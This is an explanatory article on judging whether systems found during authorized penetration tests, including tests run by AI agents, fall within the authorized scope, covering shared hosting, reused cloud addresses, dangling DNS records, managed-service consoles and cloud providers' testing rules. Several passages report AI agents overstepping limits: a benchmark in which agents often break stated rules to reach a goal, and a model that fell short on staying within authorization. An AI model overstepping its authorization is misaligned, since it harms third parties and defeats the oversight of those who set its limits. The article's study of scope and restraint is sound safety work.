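# Systems Discovered During an Authorized Intrusion Whose Place in the Target Scope Is Unclear

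## What makes a discovered system's place in scope unclear?

An authorized intrusion is an attempt to break into computer systems with advance permission from a party that has the authority to give it. The most familiar kind is the penetration test, in which an organization hires specialists to attack its systems and report what they got into. In a red-team exercise, the attackers imitate a particular adversary, often without warning the defenders, so the organization also learns how its staff respond. Armed forces, intelligence services and police also carry out authorized intrusions, with permission from a government or a court and usually without asking the target's owner.

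The scope of an engagement is the set of systems and actions that the authorizing party has permitted. The rules of engagement are its written conditions: targets, exclusions, permitted methods, times and contacts. According to *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the rules give the test team authority to act "without the need for additional permissions". Testers can therefore work for days without asking for approval, but this becomes a problem when they find a system that the rules don't clearly include or exclude.

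AI agents now do some of this work. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. The companies that build agents are having trouble keeping them within their limits. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the GPT-6.1 Astra model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI had just dropped the model's planned October release.

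### How a customer writes a scope

An asset is anything the agent can act on, such as a machine, application, account, data store or network. Scopes list identifiers, which are labels for assets, and rarely describe the assets themselves. The identifiers are nearly always network addresses or domain names.

An IP address, such as 198.51.100.7, is the number a network uses to deliver traffic to a machine. A customer with many machines lists an address range instead. In 198.51.100.0/24, the 24 means that the first 24 of the address's 32 binary digits are fixed. The other eight can vary, so the range holds 2^8 = 256 addresses; a range ending in /n holds 2^(32−n). A domain name, such as `alder.example`, is a memorable label that the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into IP addresses. An asterisk stands for whatever comes before the rest of the name, so `*.alder.example` covers `mail.alder.example`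 and `portal.alder.example`. Scope documents often don't specify whether it also covers `alder.example` itself.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) advises organizations to list the addresses or ranges that testers may examine and to keep a separate list of exclusions, by address and preferably also by name. Its example of an exclusion is a payroll database too important to risk. It also says the plan should name a point of contact for questions about scope. (The authorizing contact is the person who can confirm or amend the scope during the engagement.) But *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) written by working testers, mentions clients who give only the name of their organization and expect the testers to identify everything else.

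Scopes for AI agents take much the same form. Help Net Security's *Novee infrastructure pentesting maps whether an attacker can reach your crown jewels* (2026) describes a commercial agent whose customers list the ranges it may test, mark systems it must not touch and flag production systems that need gentler handling. The agent then decides what to investigate based on what it finds.

The full text of a scope seldom becomes public, but *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) includes one. In the study, ten human professionals and several AI agents, including the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, tested the computer science networks of a large research university. The agents' prompt contained instructions to find and exploit every vulnerability within scope, followed by a list of twelve address ranges, seven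 public and five private. One constraint was "Do NOT access or test any address outside the defined scope." Another line limited use of the supplied login credentials to the same addresses.

This scope text is relatively strict because every address is either on the list or off it, and a program can instantly check which. But the university gave permission to test a set of addresses rather than particular machines. The twelve ranges contain 7,968 addresses, so the paper's figure of about 8,000 hosts evidently counts addresses, whether or not a machine was using each one. Any device that joined the network at a listed address during the test came into scope. One ARTEMIS configuration reported an unprotected Philips Hue bridge, a small box that controls light bulbs. The list would have been the same whether the bridge belonged to the university or a member of staff had brought it from home.

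Lin and colleagues say that they observed no out-of-scope activity, with a researcher watching each session live. They defined out-of-scope activity as contact with any system not explicitly listed in the approved ranges, including systems belonging to vendors and cloud providers. This is good evidence that the agents kept to the list, but weaker evidence that the university had the right to authorize testing of everything on it, because contact with a third party's machine at a listed address would not obviously have counted as a violation.

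The human participants' instructions told them to pause and request explicit permission if an action seemed more likely to do harm than good, and gave them a university contact for questions. The agents' prompt names nobody to ask. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark of how testing agents verify vulnerabilities when the target supplies misleading evidence, goes further and forbids the agent to ask the user for clarification. It limits scope to one declared web origin and the paths beneath it. Forbidding questions is reasonable in a benchmark, where there is no client to answer, but in a live engagement it would leave the agent to settle every doubt alone.

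### Three questions that a list merges

A list of identifiers appears to answer a single question, whether the agent may attack this thing. It actually runs three together:

1. Which system does the identifier denote now?
2. Who controls that system?
3. Who may permit an intrusion into it?

When the customer signs the agreement, the target address usually leads to the customer's server, the customer's staff run that server, and the customer has the authority to let someone attack it. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

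A hospital might list an address as in scope because an old test server uses it. A week later, its technicians retire the server and give the address to the machine that controls the infusion pumps. The address is still on the list, and the hospital runs the new machine and has the right to permit a test of it, but nobody meant to permit this one.

Who runs a system is also evidence about who may permit an intrusion, but it isn't conclusive. For example, the address might still lead to the intended machine, a scanner archive, but an outside contractor might administer it under a contract that lets the hospital authorize security tests. If an agent saw the contractor's name on the login page and concluded that the archive was off limits, it would be making a mistake, though a harmless one.

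In another case, the hospital owns a research database, its own staff run it, and the address is correct, but an agreement with the study's sponsor forbids any testing without the sponsor's consent. The hospital therefore cannot authorize the test alone. PTES similarly says of clients whose systems are hosted by outside companies that "they do not speak for their third party providers". NIST likewise expects written consent from the owner of another network when that network houses some of the client's systems.

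Both handbooks tell testers to check before starting that the listed targets belong to the client. PTES warns of breaking into a machine and learning later that it belonged to a hospital or a government agency. An initial check helps only with the listed addresses on that day, not with assets discovered during the test or identifiers that change after the check. A reassigned address is an address that one customer has released and another now uses. A dangling DNS record is a domain-name record that still points to a resource its owner has given up.

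An ordinary scope instruction can leave a system's status unclear, as David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) show in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*. Their sample engagement letter tells an agent to test the subdomains of `example.com`. They ask whether a subdomain still counts if DNS sends it to another company's content-delivery network (servers that store copies of many customers' web pages) or to a private internal address. They also consider a page at `api.example.com` that redirects to `admin.example-corp.com`. In their worked example, the software that enforces the agent's limits allows the request that produces the redirect but blocks the agent from following it, because the new name is outside the written pattern. The rule is clear and easy to enforce, but applying it doesn't establish whether `example-corp.com` is the same client under another name.

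Scope can be unclear even when the client owns every system involved. *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments*, a practitioner's note, describes a test that excludes web applications. The tester finds a flaw in PHP, the language many such applications run on, that would give control of the underlying server. The flaw could be classed as a web application problem, which is excluded, or as a server problem. The note attributes such exclusions to office politics, because separate teams maintain the two layers, pay for tests from separate budgets and take the blame separately. It suggests asking the client, before the work begins, whom to contact first if the work seems to be going out of scope.

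### Doubt and temptation

An agent that comes across an asset has to judge whether it is in scope, out of scope or undetermined. An undetermined asset is easy to confuse with one that is plainly out of scope but very useful to attack. Both can lead to an agent entering a system it should not be in, though through different failures.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security tasks in which the agent can reach its goal only by breaking a stated rule. In one, the agent logs in to a helpdesk as an ordinary analyst and has to recover a code from a ticket that the analyst cannot see. The client has instructed the agent to avoid changing ticket ownership. The agent can find an internal function in the site's documentation that would let the analyst take over the ticket and read it. The agent may try to open the ticket directly, since the client asked for that test,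 but reassigning the ticket is a violation.

Across eight models, the share of runs that stayed within the rules ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. The researchers treat the violation rates as an upper bound for work in which a permitted route to the goal also exists, because the agent in these tests always had to choose between the goal and the rule. To keep the rule clear, they audited each task so that no grader would confuse the authorized attempt with the forbidden shortcut. The scores therefore measure restraint when the boundary is clear, and may not predict how the same models would treat a boundary that a careful reader cannot locate.

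*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a client who authorizes every subdomain of `example.com` except `staging.example.com`. An agent that attacks `staging.example.com` has disobeyed, but the status of `internal-staging.example.com` is less clear. Under a literal reading, the agent may attack it, since the client excluded only the other name. But a client who wanted its staging systems (the copies on which developers try out changes) left alone would be dismayed. The paper proposes software that estimates the probability that an asset is in scope and refers uncertain cases to a person. Its score of 0.55 for this name is illustrative and doesn't come from an experiment.

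An asset's scope verdict can also become outdated. Re-resolution means deciding the verdict again after new evidence appears or time passes, and agents seem poorly equipped for it. Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) reports on a review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 studies. Agents often lost track of assets, credentials, routes and authorization between stages of an attack. They kept using outdated information or recorded it under the wrong asset. Most of the studies used laboratories and practice targets, which probably change less than a working network.

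### The Alder Health example

Alder Health, a fictional hospital, commissions a penetration test by an AI agent and authorizes two targets, the range 198.51.100.0/24 and the names under `*.alder.example`. The rules of engagement name an authorizing contact in the hospital's security office but don't cover unlisted systems. During the test, the agent finds five things.

- **(A) The portal.** `portal.alder.example`, where patients book appointments, matches the authorized pattern. It runs on a web server that a hosting company shares among many customers. Each customer is a tenant, with its own separated portion of the system. Does the permission stop at Alder's pages, or does it extend to the server software that every tenant depends on?

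- **(B) The address.** A machine inside the authorized range answers with a login page that bears no trace of the hospital. Alder may have released that address to its internet provider, which may have passed it to another customer. If so, the list permits an attack on a stranger.

- **(C) The console.** A password on a hospital server opens the console of a managed service provider (MSP), a company that runs information technology for several client organizations. This one serves 40, and Alder is among them. The console is on neither list, yet it controls machines that are. One careless command could reach the other 39 clients.

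- **(D) The laboratory.** From a hospital server, a route leads through a partner laboratory's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link between networks, to machines that hold test results for Alder's patients. The route begins in scope. Nothing on the way marks where the hospital's authority ends.

- **(E) The token.** A settings file on an authorized server contains a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It opens Alder's account with an outside payroll service. This is a SaaS integration, a standing connection that lets an outside software service read or change an organization's data. The token is Alder's, the records concern Alder's staff, and the service belongs to someone else. An exclusion list on NIST's model would enter the payroll database by name and address, but Alder has no payroll machine to enter.

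## When does an address or domain name point to someone else's system?

Alder Health controls the domain name of its patient portal, asset A, but not the portal's address. Different organizations often control the two, and either can change after a customer has written its scope.

### One address, many websites

Suppose the hosting company's server is at 203.0.113.40, outside Alder's authorized range. A patient's browser looks up `portal.alder.example` in DNS and gets that address. It then connects to the server and sends the site's name twice, once while setting up encryption and again in the request itself. The server uses the name to choose which customer's pages to send back. If the browser requested `bakery.example` from the same address, it might get a bakery's website. If it sent no name, it would get whichever site the hosting company has set as the default.

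The address therefore identifies only the server. If an agent looks up the portal's address and then tests that address alone, its tests may never reach the portal. This mistake is easy to make because many scanning tools take addresses as input.

*The web is still small after more than a decade* (2020) found that more than 60% of websites shared hosting with at least ten others, while 17.5%, mostly popular ones, had their own servers. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a Stanford study found that 0.9% of addresses accounted for 80% of domains in 2015, and that by 2024 only 0.2% of addresses did.

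However, averages are a poor guide to how many domains a particular address serves. One address at the website builder Wix serves more than 5 million domains, but the median Wix address serves four. Amazon, Cloudflare and Google Cloud spread their customers more evenly, with thousands of domains on each address. An agent that goes beyond a site and targets its address could affect almost nobody or thousands of organizations, depending on the provider.

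The agent can use this to settle asset A by treating it as two assets. The portal (its pages, login, booking forms and the code behind them) is in scope because the name matches the authorized pattern and Alder runs the site. The web server software, the operating system and the other customers' sites are out of scope because the hosting company controls the server, the server's address is on neither list, and nothing in the rules of engagement indicates that the company agreed to a test. Written consent from the company would change the verdict on this second asset.

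The agent also has to consider whether its tests of the portal could affect other customers on the server. Flooding the booking form with requests could slow every site hosted there. A flaw in the form might let the agent run commands on the machine, where other customers keep their files. The agent can report that flaw without using it to go further.

### A provider's machine in front of the client's

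A reverse proxy is a machine that accepts visitors' requests on behalf of another server, called the origin, and passes them on. Content delivery networks consist largely of reverse proxies, which answer some requests from stored copies without contacting the origin. When a site uses a reverse proxy, DNS gives visitors the proxy's address instead of the origin's.

Suppose Alder puts `www.alder.example` behind such a network and keeps the origin at 198.51.100.20, inside the authorized range. A program that enforces the range will look up the name, get the provider's address and block the connection, even though the hospital wants the site tested. If the program enforces the name pattern instead, it will let the agent send any traffic to the provider's machine, which the hospital didn't intend either.

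Whose system the agent is testing depends on which machine the request targets. If the proxy passes the request on and Alder's application handles it, the agent is testing Alder's system. An attempt to exploit the proxy or tamper with its stored pages tests the provider's product, and may harm visitors to other customers' sites.

An agent can also misread what it finds behind a proxy. The provider's filter, rather than Alder, may have blocked a request, and a page may be a cached copy of one that Alder deleted yesterday.

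### Addresses that change hands

Cloud providers rent out computers for as little as a few minutes and lend many of them a public IP address from a shared pool. When the customer shuts the machine down, the provider returns the address to the pool and gives it to someone else. Pauley and McDaniel, in *Cloud Squatting*, trace this reuse to the scarcity of addresses in IPv4, the older format that most scopes use. The newer format, IPv6, has so many addresses that providers would never need to reuse one.

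Cloud providers can reuse released addresses quickly. In 2017, Borgolte, Fiebig and colleagues repeatedly requested and released addresses at Amazon and Microsoft for 39 days (*Cloud Strife*, 2018). They received 1.6 million different addresses, many of them several times, for a total of $31.06. In most regions, they went through the available pool in under a day, despite deliberately working slowly.

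The same researchers then estimated how many domain names still pointed to addresses that the names' owners had given up. They collected about 130 million names that pointed to three large clouds and tested each address about every six hours for 60 days, by pinging it (sending a short message that asks a machine to reply) and by trying to connect to 36 commonly used ports. They counted an address as free if nothing answered. By this measure, 702,180 names (0.539%) pointed to a free address at some point. They call this figure an upper bound because a firewall can make a working machine look absent.

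About 80% of those names belonged to services that were still running but had moved, and whose owners were late in updating DNS. Another 17% belonged to abandoned services, and the remaining 2% or so had several addresses, at least one of them out of date. For names in the first group, a testing agent that repeated the lookup some hours later would often get the right address.

An agent can also end up at someone else's system by relying on old lookups. DNS software stores the answers to earlier lookups, usually for at least five minutes and often for hours, so an old address stays in use for a while even after a careful owner updates the record. An agent that looks up all its targets on Monday and works from its notes until Friday is using answers that are days old.

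*Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) examined what new customers receive at reused addresses. The researchers rented servers in one Amazon region for 101 days from March 2021 and recorded the traffic sent to 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the available pool. They received more than 5 million messages meant for cloud services that earlier customers had used, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions and people's locations. They also identified 5,446 exploitable domains, 23 of them among the 1,000 most popular.

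Much of this traffic had nothing to do with DNS. Pauley and McDaniel describe mobile apps with an old address written into their code, and a financial company whose own systems kept sending transaction data to addresses it no longer controlled. An agent could face the same problem if it finds the address of a "backup server" in a settings file on a hospital server. The file is evidence that the hospital once used the address, but the machine that answers there today could belong to anyone.

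Cloud providers have not eliminated the problem. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) still says that an adversary can capture other customers' traffic by exploiting how clouds allocate addresses.

Asset B, the machine with the unfamiliar login page, may be at a reused address. Or Alder may still hold the address and have installed equipment whose maker's login page doesn't mention the hospital. The authorized range would include the address and the machine would respond in either case, so neither fact helps the agent tell which explanation is right.

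The measured rates don't apply to this case either. The 0.539% is a share of domain names that point into clouds, and a block of addresses leased from an internet provider probably changes hands at a different rate. Asset B's status stays undetermined until the agent has evidence from outside the list about who holds the address now.

### Names that lead to an outside service

A DNS record can also make one name an alias for another. Suppose Alder sells gifts for patients at `shop.alder.example`, using an online shop service. The hospital makes that name an alias for one of the service's names, which resolves to an address. A visitor sees only `shop.alder.example`.

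*All Your DNS Records Point to Us* (Liu, Hao and Wang, 2016) uses the shop service Shopify to show how a domain name can come to lead to someone else's shop. All Shopify customers' own domain names led to the same place, so each customer claimed a name in their Shopify account to let the service tell which shop a visitor wanted. If a customer later closed the shop but forgot to delete the alias pointing the name to Shopify, someone else could claim the name and put up their own shop there. Most of the services the researchers considered did not check whether the person claiming a name owned it.

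An alias under `*.alder.example` could therefore lead to Alder's own account with an outside service, to an error page, or to a stranger's site, and the name would match the authorized pattern in all three cases. If the account is Alder's, the agent is in much the same position as with the portal, because the hospital owns the content but not the systems that run the service. If a stranger has claimed the name, Alder has no authority over the site, but the stale alias in its DNS records is still a security flaw that Alder would want to know about.

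Liu and colleagues searched for dangling records among domains that appeared in a list of the million most popular between 2010 and 2016, and among some 570,000 names belonging to leading commercial, university and government domains. They looked for three causes: released cloud addresses, abandoned accounts at nine outside services, and expired domains. They confirmed 791 dangling records. Another 5,982 records pointed to cloud addresses that did not respond in two scans a month apart, but the researchers had not managed to obtain those addresses.

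The difference between Liu's 791 and Borgolte's 702,180 comes mostly from their methods. Liu and colleagues examined far fewer names and counted a record pointing to an address as confirmed only after a cloud provider had given them that address. Borgolte and colleagues counted every address that failed to answer.

Liu and colleagues found mundane causes. Start-ups had closed or changed their name but kept renewing the domain. The bakery chain Panera still had the name `books.panerabread.com` from a bookselling arrangement with Amazon that had apparently ended. A hospital that has discontinued projects over a few years could easily have similar leftover names.

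Criminals take over domain names that lead to cloud services. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, monitored such names belonging to governments, universities and large companies. They began in January 2020 with 1.5 million names and had 3.1 million after three years. They compared weekly copies of each site, looked for changes that appeared on many unrelated sites at once, and checked by hand that the new content was malicious. They found 20,904 hijacks, a third of which lasted more than 65 days. Three quarters of all the hijacks were used to manipulate search engine rankings.

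None of the hijackers had used a released address. Frieß and colleagues attribute this to cost, because a cloud provider assigns addresses at random from a large pool, whereas many services let a customer choose the exact name that a previous customer gave up. The finding makes deliberate takeover of a released address less of a concern, but it has little bearing on asset B. An innocent company can receive Alder's old address by chance, and a study that searched for malicious content would not have counted that company.

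Their work also shows why a quick check can mislead an agent. When they tried to contact the hijacked cloud-hosted names in their data, 72% answered a ping, 93% accepted a connection on a web port, and 89% returned a page when asked for the site by name. On a shared server, the machine can be running when the site is gone, so an agent has to request the site itself to learn whether it is still there.

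More recent counts are narrower. *Danglegeddon* (2026), by the security company Silent Push, reports 16,000 dangling names across 12,500 domains. But Silent Push chose government bodies and Fortune 500 companies and began with Microsoft's services, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate for an ordinary organization. *Dangling CNAMEs* (Rudgers, 2026) describes a campaign that used abandoned aliases to take over names at universities including Berkeley and Columbia. *Summarizing DNS & Security Academic Conference Papers in 2025* (Lu, 2026) lists 20 papers, but none has a title suggesting a new general count. The best broad rate is still the one from 2017, and cloud hosting has changed considerably since.

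### When the whole domain changes owner

A domain owner pays to register a domain for a fixed period. If Alder let `alder.example` lapse and someone else registered it, the new owner would immediately control every name under the authorized pattern.

Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, studied records in other systems that still depend on a domain after its ownership ends. They compared systems that check ownership at different times. Maven Central, a public library of Java software, checks once, when a publisher registers, and 15% of its publisher names depended on a domain whose ownership had since ended or changed. The share was 24% for a blockchain naming system that also checked once. Web certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right site, expire after a limited time. Among certificates for newly created domains, the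 share was about 3%. A newer version of the blockchain system checks ownership at every use, which prevents outdated records.

As with Maven Central, someone checks the targets on a scope list once, at the start, and everyone relies on the result afterwards. The percentages don't carry over, because a penetration test lasts weeks and these registries have been accumulating entries for years. But the comparison suggests an easy improvement for long engagements: the agent could check who holds a domain shortly before it acts.

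### Redirects

A redirect happens later than an alias, after the agent has looked up the name and connected to a server. The server responds with an instruction to go to another web address. Browsers and many testing tools follow such instructions automatically. Unlike an alias, a redirect changes the name the agent is visiting, which is why the software in David and colleagues' example could block one.

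A website's owner can redirect visitors to any other site without asking that site's owner. Alder could send its visitors to an encyclopedia article about influenza, though this would give it no authority over the encyclopedia. A redirect is evidence that Alder wants its visitors to reach the destination, but the destination still needs its own scope verdict.

However, blocking every redirect can leave part of the portal untested. The portal might send patients to an outside company's page to enter their passwords and then bring them back. If the agent can't visit that page, it can't log in or test anything behind the login. A scope covers actions as well as systems, so the rules of engagement can allow the agent to sign in there as a patient would but forbid it to attack the page.

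### Private addresses that repeat

Internet standards set aside some address ranges for private networks. The largest, 10.0.0.0/8, contains 16,777,216 addresses. Any organization may use them internally without asking permission, and the public internet doesn't carry traffic to them. The hospital, the partner laboratory, the hosting company and a nearby household can therefore each have a different machine at 10.20.5.12.

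Pauley and McDaniel recommend that cloud customers use private addresses to avoid reuse, because these addresses stay within one organization. This works as long as the networks stay separate. Once Alder and the laboratory connect their networks through a VPN, 10.20.5.12 might lead to the hospital's scanner archive from one server and to the laboratory's blood analyzer from another, depending on each server's routes.

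Technicians often deal with such clashes through address translation, which makes the laboratory's machines appear to the hospital under an unused range, such as 10.99.0.0/16. This prevents misdelivery, but the laboratory's machines then have addresses that look like part of the hospital's network.

Clashes become very likely when one company connects to many clients. If each of the 40 clients of Alder's managed service provider picked one of the 256 blocks of the form 10.x.0.0/16 at random, the probability that at least two picked the same block would be 1 − (255/256) × (254/256) × … × (217/256), or about 96%. Real administrators tend to choose blocks that are easy to remember, such as 10.0.0.0/16 and 10.1.0.0/16, which makes clashes even more likely.

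A private address therefore identifies a system only when paired with the network it belongs to. The university scope that Lin and colleagues published listed five private ranges, which made sense because the test took place on the university's own network. If an agent copied those ranges into its notes and then crossed into a partner's network, the partner's systems could have addresses that matched them.

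### Organizations that share a name

A hospital called Alder Health could easily share its name with an unrelated chain of clinics in another city. If the hospital is the client and supplies only its name, as some clients do, the agent has to search for the other details. It may find `alderhealth.example`, a medical site with the right name in the heading and a page for booking appointments, but such a site could equally belong to the clinics. The agent needs a detail that distinguishes the two, such as a street address or a domain that the client has confirmed. A name collision led to one intrusion by an AI agent in 2026.

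Spelling mistakes can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues found that the retailer `customizedgirl.com` had listed three domains to receive its email, including the expired `shoplattitude.com`. They suspected that the retailer had meant `shoplatitude.com`, with one t fewer. Anyone could have registered the misspelled domain and received some of the retailer's email. An agent that assumed the retailer owned every domain in its records would have wrongly included `shoplattitude.com`.

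Even an exact name can point to two different machines. Many organizations run one DNS service for their staff and another for the public, and the two can give different answers for the same name. If Alder does this, `records.alder.example` might lead to a database when the agent looks it up from inside the hospital and to an outside company's web page when it looks it up from the internet.

### The seizure of No-IP's domains

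In 2014, a court order let Microsoft take control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a dynamic DNS provider. The result shows how many people an action can affect when its scope is defined by domain name. A home internet connection often changes its address, so No-IP gives each customer a hostname, such as `smith.provider.example`, and keeps it pointing to the customer's current address. People used these hostnames for home security cameras, small websites and remote access to office computers, and some used them to control malware.

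Microsoft based its case on malware. It had detected more than 7.4 million infections by two malware families among its customers, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Sues To Seize Domains Responsible For Millions Of Infections* (2014). Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft told the court No-IP had "consistently failed to take sufficient steps" against the abuse. Microsoft planned to answer all DNS requests for the seized domains itself, filter out more than 18,400 malicious hostnames and let the remaining traffic through.

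Some of the remaining traffic did not get through. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* says that nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working and that 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable. It blames misconfigured Microsoft servers that could not handle billions of requests a day. Microsoft claimed to have built a robust infrastructure for the job. On the morning after the seizure, it said that it had fixed an error and that all the domains were working, a claim No-IP calls false.

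The two companies also disagreed about the malicious names. No-IP says that Microsoft listed 22,000 and that only a fraction were still active. Its marketing manager told Krebs on Security that the company could find little more than 2,000. No-IP also says that Microsoft never reported the abuse before going to court, and that an email or phone call would have been enough to get the names removed.

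The damage figures come from No-IP, which had good reason to emphasize the harm, but independent reporting supports its claim that service was disrupted. The day after the seizure, Ullrich (2014) described widespread problems for legitimate customers in *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* and said that Microsoft was apparently unable to filter and answer all the requests. Microsoft returned 22 of the domains on July 2 and the last on July 3. Lemos (2014) reported in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* that the last users took nearly a week to get back online. The companies settled, and No-IP later described the outage as unintentional.

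The seizure affected about 270 hostnames for every one it targeted, based on Microsoft's count of 18,400 malicious names and No-IP's count of 5 million affected ones. All 23 domains were correctly identified as No-IP's, but millions of other people depended on the hostnames under them.

A penetration test can go wrong in the same way if its scope includes a domain that a provider shares among customers. Suppose Alder ran its booking system at `alder-booking.cloudhost.example`, a hostname assigned by its cloud provider. If an employee entered `*.cloudhost.example` in the scope, the pattern would also match every other customer's site. The scope needs to give the full hostname.

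## Who can permit testing of a system that several organizations share?

Asset B is hard to classify because the agent can't tell who owns it. The agent does know who owns asset C, the managed service provider's console, but Alder shares it with 39 other clients, so Alder alone can't authorize a test of it.

An organization can permit an intrusion only into what it controls. When several organizations control parts of a system, the agent needs consent from each one whose part it would enter or disturb. To identify them, it has to ask who owns the equipment, who administers it and whose data it holds. These are often different organizations.

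### A tenant on a cloud platform

Suppose Alder stores old scans in a tenant at a large cloud provider. The provider owns the machines and administers the software that divides them among customers. Alder administers its tenant, so it decides who can log in, which files are public and which programs run. The same machines may hold the data of other customers, whom Alder can't identify.

Alder can permit a test of its own settings, such as a check of whether a stranger can open the scans, if the provider's terms allow it. Only the provider can permit an attack on the platform underneath. An attack on another customer's tenant would need that customer's consent as well.

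Customers seldom need to ask the provider for permission to test their own tenants, because the largest providers have given it to all customers in advance. Microsoft stopped requiring approval for tests on Azure, its cloud platform, in June 2017. The table compares the published rules of AWS (Amazon Web Services) and Microsoft with those in Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*.

| Provider | What customers may test without asking | What the provider forbids | Other customers |
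|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Resources in their own account | Tests of AWS's own services, or of AWS infrastructure outside the account | Off limits, because their resources are outside the account |
| Microsoft | Their own tenant and virtual machines | Denial-of-service tests, use of other people's credentials, and any step beyond proving that a flaw exists | No access without explicit permission; after accidental access, testers must stop, notify Microsoft and delete the data |
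| Google | Their own projects | Anything that breaks its acceptable use policy or terms of service | Tests must not affect their applications |

The general permission has exceptions that an agent could easily miss. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, customers can skip prior approval only for "listed services". Connect Customer, which companies use to run call centers, is not on the list. AWS tests it internally and allows no customer penetration tests, citing the risk of damage. A hospital that runs its phone system on Connect Customer therefore could not authorize a penetration test of that system, even if it owned the AWS account and administered everything in it.

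The name of the exercise can also determine whether a tester needs approval. AWS doesn't require approval for a penetration test of a customer's own account, but it requires a request for a red-team exercise, simulated phishing or malware testing. Two agents might take the same steps against the same servers, and only the one working on a red-team exercise would need a request.

Microsoft's ban on going beyond proof of a flaw is harder to interpret. It forbids testers to search a compromised system for files or passwords, or to move from it to another system, which are ordinary stages of a penetration test. The rules apply to products, services and infrastructure that Microsoft owns or manages, so the ban may be aimed at the platform and not at a virtual machine that Alder manages on it. But Microsoft applies the same rules to customers who test their own resources, and doesn't explain how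 the two cases differ. Alder should get an answer from Microsoft before letting an agent move between its virtual machines on Azure.

Microsoft permits one kind of attack on the shared platform itself. Customers may try to break out of the containers (walled-off spaces) in which some of its services run different customers' programs. If they succeed, they must stop immediately and report it. Microsoft can permit the attempt because it runs the containers, but whatever lies outside them may belong to someone else.

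The rules can also differ between regions. Azure's instructions for its service in China require customers to obtain approval in advance, with at least seven days' notice. However, the paragraph before this requirement says that customers don't need advance approval, so an agent that stopped reading there would think it had permission. That statement also appears in Microsoft's international guidance and is probably a leftover.

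Even a provider's permission may not cover everything on its platform. Google says that an outside company, Trifacta, runs and secures Cloud Dataprep, a service that customers use with their Google Cloud projects. Google also offers other companies' services that it does not secure. If Alder used one of these services, Google's general permission would not mean that the other company had agreed to a test.

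### What a working password proves

A system accepts any password that matches its stored record, so a successful login doesn't show that anyone with authority over the system has agreed to let the agent in. An open network route is even weaker evidence, since it may exist only because nobody thought to block it.

The word "authorization" adds to the confusion because in software it means checking what an account may do. The console might allow an administrator's account to restart any client's server, and the check would succeed whether an employee or a testing agent had logged in. The software has no record of what the provider agreed to in Alder's penetration test.

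Penetration testers use passwords that they find. Alder wants to know whether a password found on one hospital server opens another, and the agent may try it because both servers are in scope and the rules of engagement permit the method. To try the same password on the service provider's console, the agent needs the provider's permission. Each time the agent uses a credential, it therefore has to check that it has permission to test the destination.

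Microsoft's current rules explicitly forbid testers from using any credential that isn't their own, however they got it, even if someone has already leaked it to the public. An earlier version, *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*, barred testers from other customers' data but did not mention credentials.

Customers of AWS's testing agent enter target domains in one list and "accessible" domains in another, according to AWS's *Create a penetration test*. The agent can visit accessible domains to log in or move through the customer's site, but doesn't test them. The second list is for outside services such as Okta, which handles logins, and Stripe, which handles payments. Alder could use it for the outside login page that its patient portal depends on.

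Customers must also prove they control each target domain, for instance by adding a record to its DNS. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* says this proof covers every subdomain. If Alder proved it controlled `alder.example`, that proof would also cover `shop.alder.example`, but Alder still couldn't authorize an attack on the outside company that runs the shop.

### A managed service provider's console

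The service provider owns the console or rents it from a software maker, and the provider's staff administer it. The console holds the settings, and often the passwords, for all 40 clients' machines. Alder can consent to tests of its own machines, including those the provider looks after, but it needs the provider's consent to test the console. Before agreeing, the provider would have to check its contracts with the other 39 clients, because a test might expose their data or interrupt their service.

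The July 2021 attack on Kaseya's customers shows that one console can give access to many organizations' computers. Service providers use Kaseya's console, VSA, to manage their clients' computers. Criminals attacked providers that ran VSA on their own servers, then used it to infect the providers' clients with ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays.

Kaseya (2021) said that attackers had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers and compromised about 800 to 1,500 businesses downstream, or 16 to 30 for each breached customer. Many businesses of this kind, such as dentists' offices and local restaurants, have fewer than 30 employees and might never have heard of Kaseya. The company stressed that the damage was small compared with the 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses its customers managed. A service provider's client would care more about the number of businesses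 affected per breached provider, because it indicates how many others share the risk when someone breaks into their provider's console.

The count was early and came from a company with an interest in a low figure. The Record's *Kaseya* reported that the company had already raised its number of breached customers from 40 to 60. The Star's *number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021) reported that outside experts suspected the estimate of downstream businesses was also too low.

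The response also affected organizations that the attackers had not reached. *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that Kaseya shut down the version of VSA it hosted itself, although it had no evidence of a breach there. Alder's service provider might also shut down its console if it noticed an unexplained login. Even a test that changed nothing could then leave 40 organizations without technical support for a day.

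Asset C is therefore out of scope. The console is on neither list, it belongs to the service provider, and nothing suggests that the provider has agreed to a test. The agent should not log in even to check, because that would already be an intrusion into the provider's system. The agent can report where it found the password and which console the password appears to open.

Even if the agent used the console only to send commands to Alder's own servers, which are in scope, it would still be operating the provider's system with the provider's password, at some risk to the other clients. Alder's consent covers its own servers, so the agent can test them by a route that doesn't pass through the console.

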